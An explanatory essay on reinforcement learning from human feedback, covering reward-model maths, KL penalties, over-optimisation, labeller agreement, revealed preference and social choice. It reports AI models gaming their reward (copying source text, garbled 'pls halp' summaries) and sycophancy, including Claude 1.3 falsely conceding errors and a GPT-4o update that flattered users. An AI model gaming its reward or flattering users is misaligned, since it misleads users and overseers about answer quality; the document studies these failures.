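In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave it four tasks: continuing a book passage cheerfully, continuing one with vivid description, summarising news articles, and summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit. Labellers picked the best of four texts at a time, and the reward model used Luce's formula to turn these choices into scores.

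About 5,000 human choices were enough to train the model in each style. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred its cheerful continuations in 77% of cases to those of a model trained with an automatic classifier of product reviews, so using human judgements had improved the results.

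Training the models to summarise took 60,000 human choices for each kind of text and worked less well. The trained models mostly copied, taking 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries straight from the post and 98% of those in their news summaries straight from the article. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better.

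The instructions told labellers to mark down false statements but did not mention copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the trained model's summaries of each kind and found 26 of one and 29 of the other accurate, compared with 6 of each from the original model. Labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, which accuracy alone doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers looked for copying because it was a quick way to check a summary. The reward model had learned to predict the labellers' choices, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

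In another run, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty meant to keep the text natural. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that would get the lowest possible score. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

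An earlier version of the project had asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as labellers got used to the changing model. People's feedback to the virtual dog had similarly depended on its past behaviour.

### Better summaries, at a price

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed those who did worst. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each without seeing the original post. The researchers trained only on Reddit posts, where copying the opening makes a poor summary, and limited summaries to 48 tokens (words or parts of words).

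The final data set had 64,832 comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the original posters' own in 61% of cases. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

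Part of the improvement came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over imitation. After correcting for length, labellers still preferred that model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and nobody paid labellers to spend as long writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that the method works, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them.

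### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost anything a customer might type. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, and training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
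2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons. Because these overlap heavily, the model learned them too closely when the researchers shuffled them in with the rest, so they kept each prompt's comparisons together.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to score highly on about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody supplied any labels.

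Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of cases, or 71% when GPT-3 received examples of what to do. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

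The labelling also affected how the models answered. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there were many theories. The researchers suspected that it hedged so much partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. They had also asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the reward and the evaluation measured slightly different things.

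Training on the reward alone made the models worse at some standard language tests, including translation. Ouyang and colleagues mostly reversed this decline by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training.

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained language models to be both helpful and harmless. According to a follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), labellers chose the more helpful of two answers to provide the helpfulness comparisons. For harmlessness, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and compared the results. A model trained on both kinds of comparison was significantly more harmless than one trained only for helpfulness. Like the designer of the self-driving taxi, the developers had to combine several aims in one reward, but they didn't have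 to specify how much weight each aim should get because the comparisons determined it.

Bai and colleagues used new feedback to update the reward model and the policy about once a week, a slower version of the continuous labelling used for the Atari games. They report that the training improved results on almost all language tests and was compatible with specialised training in programming.

### The reward model's loss

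Apart from the choices among four texts in 2019, the reward models learned from pairs of answers. Training adjusts a network $r$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, the two $y$ are the answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The formula is the error from the 2017 system, except that each answer gets a single score instead of a sum over a clip, and there is no allowance for random choices. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's 2023 paper prints the formula with the sign reversed, and a network that minimised that version would learn to score rejected answers above preferred ones.

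Suppose labellers compare the same two answers 100 times and prefer the first 75 times. The average loss then depends on the gap as follows:

| Gap between the scores | Predicted share for the first answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.80 |

The best gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, because it exactly reproduces the labellers' disagreement. A model that predicts near-unanimity does worse than one that guesses at random. At this stage, the score accurately describes how divided the labellers were.

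### How a majority becomes near-certainty

The language model then trains on the score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. For each answer, the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model's probability for the answer, $\pi$ is the trained model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer ten times as probable and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved.

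According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from settling on a single way of answering and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks of 2019, labellers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for cheerfulness without the penalty, using the automatic classifier as the reward, one continuation included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

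The best policy for this reward can be worked out exactly. If one answer had a higher full reward than another, the model could gain by shifting some probability towards it, which would raise that answer's penalty. At the optimum, the full reward is therefore the same for every answer, and this gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

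Suppose the two answers with the 75 to 25 split start out equally likely.

1. The gap between their scores is ln 3.
2. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds become $e^{\ln 3}$, or 3 to 1. The model gives the first answer as often as the labellers preferred it.
3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap counts ten times as much. The odds become 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049 to 1.

Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their main models, and at that setting even a narrow majority becomes a large one:

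| Labellers who prefer the first answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 55 in 100 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 75 in 100 | 3 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

The score was fitted to describe disagreement between people, but training a language model to maximise it largely removes that disagreement from the model's output. The 25 dissenting choices narrow the gap in scores but hardly affect what the model writes.

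The odds describe the policy that training moves towards, and a real run may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues calculated the best possible policy for their automatic reward and found that their models still scored significantly below it after two million practice texts. Values of $\beta$ from different papers also aren't directly comparable, because Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a standard spread, which changes what a gap of ln 3 means.

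Removing disagreement is often reasonable. If the 25 minority choices came from slips or careless reading, nobody would want a model that gave the worse answer a quarter of the time. But if they came from people with different tastes or interests, the model now gives those people the majority's answer almost every time. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so the formula strengthens the model's preference for the majority's answer either way.

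### What the transfer left out

Researchers applied the same reinforcement learning mathematics to language models, although much of the problem it was designed for was absent. A language model writes one token at a time, and Stiennon and colleagues treated each token as a step, but their reward model scored only the complete summary. A summary with four true statements and one invented one therefore gets a single number. A value function that predicts the final score from the text so far can help divide the credit, but it learns only from those final scores. Similarly, MENACE's operator rewarded a blunder along with the good moves if the machine won.

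Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment" because each episode ends after one answer. When InstructGPT gave bad advice in training, nobody acted on it, and the reward reflected only how the answer would have looked to a labeller.

Language tasks also lack the kind of rules that define success in backgammon, so the main check on the reward was to ask more people. Ziegler and colleagues warn that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of labellers who trained it. Their summarisation models, which copied text from the source, had passed this kind of test.

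Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labellers who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did, so the model had not merely learned the first group's quirks. But comparing the groups can't reveal mistakes that both make, such as trusting a confident answer that neither has time to check.

### Too much of a good score

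A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those people have judged, and training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest. To test the effect, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies on an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. With light training, the summaries improved. With more, they got worse while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores ran opposite to people's preferences.

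One of the worst policies had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the paper's final models. A divergence of 14 means that the trained model's typical summary is about a million times as probable as it was before training, and at 250 that factor has more than 100 digits. One summary from this policy began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Nearly all of the policy's published examples conveyed the rough gist of the post but used the same odd phrases, and many ended with "pls halp".

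Another of the paper's tests may help explain the pleas for help. Most of the Reddit posts used for training asked for relationship advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a section where people tell embarrassing stories. The final version of the smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher about two times in three, although the question didn't belong there. If an early version had the same weakness, a policy heavily optimized against that version could have learned to exploit it.

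*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the score on the stand-in reward strictly lowers the true reward. This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

Asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the labellers. A second reward model learned from its choices, and a policy trained on this second model. The gold model could then score the policy at any point without further labelling. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, along a curve of the form

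$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, chosen here only for illustration, give the following gains over the starting model:

| KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.8 (the peak) |
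| 100 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 0 |

The gain peaks where $\ln d = a/b - 1$. Under the formula, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the constants. A developer who trains somewhat past the peak loses little, but cannot detect the loss from the reward model's own score.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the best policy helps to explain this. If the scores of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the best policy's average score rises by

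$$s\sqrt{2 \times \text{KL divergence}}$$

With $s$ at 1, the score rises by 2 at a divergence of 2 and by 4 at a divergence of 8. The line therefore shows how efficiently training increases the reward model's score, but not whether the answers are getting better or worse.

However, distance from the starting model only partly indicates the danger. Stiennon and colleagues also drew many summaries from the starting model and kept the one with the highest score. When this method and PPO reached the same average score, labellers found the summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

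The gold-model experiments are also limited, because they don't capture how human labellers get tired, change their minds and hold mistaken factual beliefs that a policy can exploit. The rise and fall in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment is important because it came from real labellers' judgements, though with far fewer measurements and no fitted formula.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers. The formula of Gao and colleagues fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well, so the evidence supports the general shape more than the formula's logarithm. Models with less capacity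 exploited answer length more strongly, but correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Developers need to know how many comparisons it takes to move the peak further out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the number of comparisons but found that it affected the constants less regularly than the reward model's size did. They did not identify an explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out. That 2026 paper shifts attention from the causes of over-optimisation to how much it limits the performance a developer can achieve, but still treats accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

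## What does a label record about the person who gave it?

Over-optimisation happens because a reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly. But even a perfect reward model would predict only which answer a labeller picks, while developers use its score to judge which answer is better. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether people's choices show what they value.

### Choice without motives

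In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that theories of consumer demand still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", although economists had largely stopped trying to measure pleasure. He proposed to start from what people buy. A shopper who buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money reveals a preference for tea, and the theory doesn't depend on her reasons.

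*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory reverses the older theory, which started with a preference and derived the choice from it. Revealed preference theory starts with the choice and treats the preference as only a formal summary of it. The theory still constrains behaviour through the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone chooses X when Y is available, they must not choose Y and not X from any other set of options that contains both.

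Samuelson himself may not have held the strict view that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. *Not a behaviorist* argues that from about mid-1938 he favoured a theory in which utilities rank options but do not measure the gaps between them. Other economists have since defended the strict view.

Sen (1973) objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that choices reflect duty, habit and ignorance as well as preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. If the fruit basket holds only an apple, she takes nothing, because she doesn't want to take the last piece. If it also holds an orange, she takes the apple. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but she likes apples just as much in both cases and follows a sensible rule. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody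 can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

A person's choice can also fail to reflect their values because they are mistaken about the facts. A student who picks a degree because she wrongly believes it leads to a job has not shown that she values the degree. Similarly, a labeller may care about truth and still pick a false answer because it looks true.

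In a 1977 passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen criticises economists for expecting a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe their actual choices. A reward model's score is used in much the same ways. It can describe people's choices without explaining their motives, just as a grocer can forecast sales of tea without knowing why people drink it. Once developers train a system to raise the score, they also rely on the score to represent people's welfare, or what the system ought to do.

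People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish not to want it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that economics should take account of such wishes. Bianchi (2016) explains that when a change of taste begins with such a wish, Hirschman considered it a change in values, which people can reason and argue about, unlike a change that follows prices. Lambert and colleagues point out that RLHF does not reflect this view. If someone enjoys hearing that they are right but wishes they cared less about it, their label records only the enjoyment.

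### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

These objections assume that a person has a preference, even if their choices disguise it. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found cases in which the way of asking helped to determine the answer. They used pairs of gambles with similar average winnings, such as these:

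| | To win | To lose | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gamble | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky gamble | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which gamble in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the gambles one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Under expected utility theory, anyone who would rather play the safe gamble should also ask more for it.

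The second experiment asked for the highest price students would pay to play, which led to lower prices and fewer reversals. In the third, students played the gambles on a roulette wheel for real money. The results were as follows:

| | Selling price, imaginary | Buying price, imaginary | Selling price, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Choices of the safe gamble | 51% | 53% | 57% |
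| Share of these with a higher price for the risky gamble | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Choices of the risky gamble | 49% | 47% | 43% |
| Share of these with a higher price for the safe gamble | 6% | 27% | 11% |

Neither indifference nor careless slips explain the reversals. In the first experiment, the students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average for choices of the safe gamble was about 3.1 whether or not they later reversed them. Students chose the two kinds of gamble about equally often overall, so slips alone would have produced as many reversals in one direction as in the other.

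In the second experiment's 49 pairs, students chose the safe gamble 73% of the time when they could lose more on the risky one, but only 34% of the time when they could lose less on it. The amounts to lose had no such effect on prices. The relative size of the prizes had a correlation of 0.55 with which gamble got the higher price, and practically none with which one students chose. A choice between two gambles has no natural starting point, but Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little.

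The third experiment was designed to rule out carelessness. Each of the 14 students answered everything three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the last round. A random counteroffer decided whether a gamble was sold, so a student's best strategy was to name exactly what it was worth to him. Six students still priced the other gamble higher every time they had chosen the safe one, and five did so sometimes.

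The experimenters then tried to talk these 11 students out of their inconsistent answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing how the inconsistency could cost them money, and two refused to change anything. In a transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student preferred a gamble he had priced at 400 points to another he had priced at 550, and the interviewer showed him the consequences step by step.

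1. He buys the risky gamble from her for 550 points.
2. He swaps it for the safe one, which he would rather play.
3. He sells her the safe one for 401 points, a point more than his price.
4. He is back where he started, minus 149 points, and she can repeat the trade indefinitely.

He saw the problem and said he might change something, but he still would not have been happier playing the risky gamble. He thought lowering its price to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational".

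The students seem to have formed their preferences between gambles like these while answering, rather than drawing on a settled ranking, and each kind of question drew their attention to something different. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore advised people to be suspicious of attempts to infer utilities from either prices or choices. They did not call the students irrational, since a rough method of pricing may save effort and do little harm outside a laboratory. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they also report the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for gambles that lose money on average.

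The researchers used pairs of gambles that were nearly equal in average value, designed so that people would often choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. The experiments therefore do not show that all preferences depend on how the question is asked. Nobody would choose $10 over $11 and then put a lower price on the $10. Labellers, however, often face two answers of similar quality, and developers collect both side-by-side comparisons and judgements of single answers. One student said that his assessment of a gamble changed when "it wasn't being compared with something", and a user who presses thumbs-up under a single answer is also judging without a comparison.

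### Taste or compliance?

Paid labellers also follow instructions. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT had written instructions to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. They were told to prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

Suppose one answer to a medical question offers a useful but doubtful guess, and another states only what is certain. A contractor who follows the instructions strictly could choose the guess during training and the cautious answer during evaluation, without any change in her own taste. Both labels would record how she applied OpenAI's standard and, in Sen's terms, would reflect duty, much like Erna's decision to leave the last apple.

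A labeller who follows written instructions rather than personal taste can be more useful, just as a driving examiner who applies the official criteria is more useful than one who passes the people he likes. But a high reward then means that an answer fits the instructions, not necessarily that the labeller liked it. For borderline cases, the InstructGPT instructions brought personal taste back in by suggesting that contractors consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them. The label doesn't show whether it came from a rule or from taste, so the reward model treats both as the same kind of evidence.

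### Labels that favour agreement

Instructions to prefer true answers help only if labellers can tell which answers are true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected for helpfulness. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model then predicted the labeller's choice from these features. It was right for 71.3% of held-out test pairs, almost as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

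No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. Training can turn even a small bias like this into a large one. If agreement raises an answer's share of the choices from 50% to 56%, the best policy with $\beta$ at 0.05 favours that answer by 124 to 1. Training amplifies the labellers' preference for truth in the same way, so when the two preferences conflict, the result depends largely on which is stronger.

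Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and paired answers that corrected them with answers that convincingly agreed with them. Crowd-workers tended to prefer a correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging answers to somebody else, so they had no reason to feel flattered, and they could not check facts on the internet. They could therefore prefer a persuasive answer simply because they could not tell that it was wrong.

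The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 showed a similar weakness. It scored the convincing false answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Agreement probably doesn't account for all of the 95% figure, because the bare corrections contained no details and labellers often like fuller answers, as the earlier experiments with summaries suggested.

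The Bradley–Terry model treats such mistakes as random noise, which more labels can average out. Averaging works when the mistakes are slips. If each labeller has a 60% chance of recognising the true answer, a majority of five independent labellers gets it right 68% of the time. But if a persuasive falsehood reduces each labeller's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding more labellers makes the wrong answer even more likely to win.

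Sharma and colleagues also tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. After a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

Biased labels only partly explain sycophancy, the tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and two forms of sycophancy increased during that training. But when the researchers instead drew several answers from an earlier model and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best, some forms decreased.

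### What a thumbs-up added

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

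OpenAI already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. It believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed. It also said that the model's memory of past conversations contributed in some cases.

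Unlike a contractor comparing answers, a user who gives a thumbs-up sees only one answer, applies no written standard, and is the person whose belief the answer confirms. The contractors in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had to find a false answer convincing to prefer it, whereas a ChatGPT user could reward one merely for being pleasant.

OpenAI's tests before the release failed to prevent the problem partly because they relied on similar judgements. In trials with a few users, they seemed to like the new model. The standard evaluations looked good too, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

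OpenAI's earlier account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This comes closer to Hirschman's distinction, since people may enjoy an answer at first and regret it on reflection. But measuring long-term satisfaction still relies on what users say or do, and some people may be content with flattery for years.

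### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems however accurately developers measure them, so better labels would not be enough.

1. People's choices depart from their values in systematic ways, which models of random error cannot capture. Choices alone do not even reveal which departures are errors. Without assumptions about the errors people make, the same behaviour fits someone who pursues their preferences and someone who consistently acts against them.
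2. People construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. A reader may prefer an answer because it is honest, or because it is kind. A single number keeps the ranking but loses the concept behind it, and some values may have no common measure.
3. A preference can be consistent and still be unacceptable. Expected utility theory cannot rule out a consistent preference for cruelty. A person's preferences also change over time and conflict between situations, which leaves it unclear which of them a system should satisfy.
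4. An AI system should therefore meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate these standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. They call their paper a broad critical review and do not claim to argue decisively for any one thesis.

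Defenders of labels can accept much of this and still argue that a label can be useful evidence of what is good without defining it. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high are still useful to someone who knows about the error. OpenAI says that data from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' data, labellers favoured truthful answers as well as agreeable ones.

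The same researchers also added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. With this addition, the same network picked less sycophantic answers. It had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

In their hardest test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers from it for each misconception, and had the reward model choose the best one. For the most difficult misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were still sycophantic. A judge that always recognised the truth could have reduced this to about 25% using the same answers. The reward model's imperfect scores helped select truthful answers, but left many available ones unchosen.

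The alternative proposed by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also needs someone to judge whether a particular answer meets the standard of a good assistant, and that person may be as easy to persuade as the crowd-workers were. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that current methods often mistake a judgement about whether an answer meets a particular norm for an overall preference. InstructGPT's contractors already judged answers by a written standard, so the practice is closer to the proposal than the term "human preferences" suggests. The main difference is that OpenAI wrote its standard itself.

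## Whose judgement does a shared reward represent?

Developers usually fit one reward model to the pooled labels of everyone they have hired. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single score and has no term for who was judging. If one labeller likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones, the formula treats their disagreement as random variation around a shared score.

### How often labellers agree

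Three early papers on language models report how often two people picked the same answer from a pair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Paper | Who is compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| | Labellers with each other, in the training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied training data, with each other | 73% |
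| | Labellers who supplied none, with each other | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |

In the summary project, labellers agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other, but the margins of error overlap, and the researchers had trained the labellers to judge as they did. When researchers discussed the pairs first, their agreement rose to about 95%. For InstructGPT, OpenAI preferred candidates who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant, which may explain its lower agreement rate. None of these rates measures how often labellers agree with the public.

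These agreement rates can't show whether people disagree because of slips or differences in taste. Suppose everyone, researchers included, recognises the better summary 83% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.83² + 0.17², or 72%, of cases, and the majority of three labellers should agree with a researcher in 78%. Stiennon and colleagues found almost exactly these rates, with 72% agreement for a single label and 77% for the majority of three. But the expected rates would be the same if nobody slipped and 17% of people sincerely preferred the other summary. Showing people the same pair several times, as Tversky did with his gambles, would help to separate the two explanations, but both OpenAI projects usually collected only one label per comparison.

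The labellers were few. Of the 21 who answered a survey for the summary project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Of the 19 who answered for InstructGPT, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Bai and colleagues began with workers based in the United States, and found when they reviewed their data that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of it. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's labellers as largely white.

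Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models depended on particular labellers. Models trained on the choices of four fifths of the labellers predicted those of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. The small gap suggests that individual quirks had little effect, but all the labellers came through the same hiring channels. The paper also names other influences on the reward: the researchers wrote the instructions, and the prompts came from customers on a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees.

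### Two ways to combine preferences

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting some modest conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
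- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings meets all of his conditions, one of which is that no single person decides the outcome. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that a voting rule that meets the other conditions must give all authority to a single labeller. That is correct, but a developer can avoid this result by giving up one of those other conditions. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns against the naive conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input untenable.

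The methods Arrow studied use only rankings, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. In 1955 John Harsanyi started from utilities instead. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

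Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights for each person's utility. Because each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary unit, somebody has to judge how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in each other's place.

Developers calculate a pooled reward from which answers each person preferred, as in an election. The reward still resembles Harsanyi's sum of individual utilities, because it gives each answer one number and training maximises the average.

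### Five people and three answers

Suppose three of five people rank answer A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. A beats each of its rivals by 3 to 2, so it would win any head-to-head vote. Now suppose all five compare every pair, and a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results:

| Comparison | Observed | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
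| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B first because its scores, like Zermelo's chess ratings, have to reproduce each item's total number of wins. Each person compares every item with the two others, and on average B wins 1.4 of its comparisons, A wins 1.2 and C wins 0.4. B's score is only about 0.3 higher than A's, but with a KL penalty of 0.05, the best policy is about 450 times as likely to produce B as A if they start out equally likely.

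This breaks Arrow's independence condition. Without C, the model would rank A first, because A beats B by 3 to 2. Adding C puts B ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and everyone thinks C is worse than B. In RLHF, the alternatives are usually other answers written by language models, so an answer's reward can depend on which other answers were included in the comparisons.

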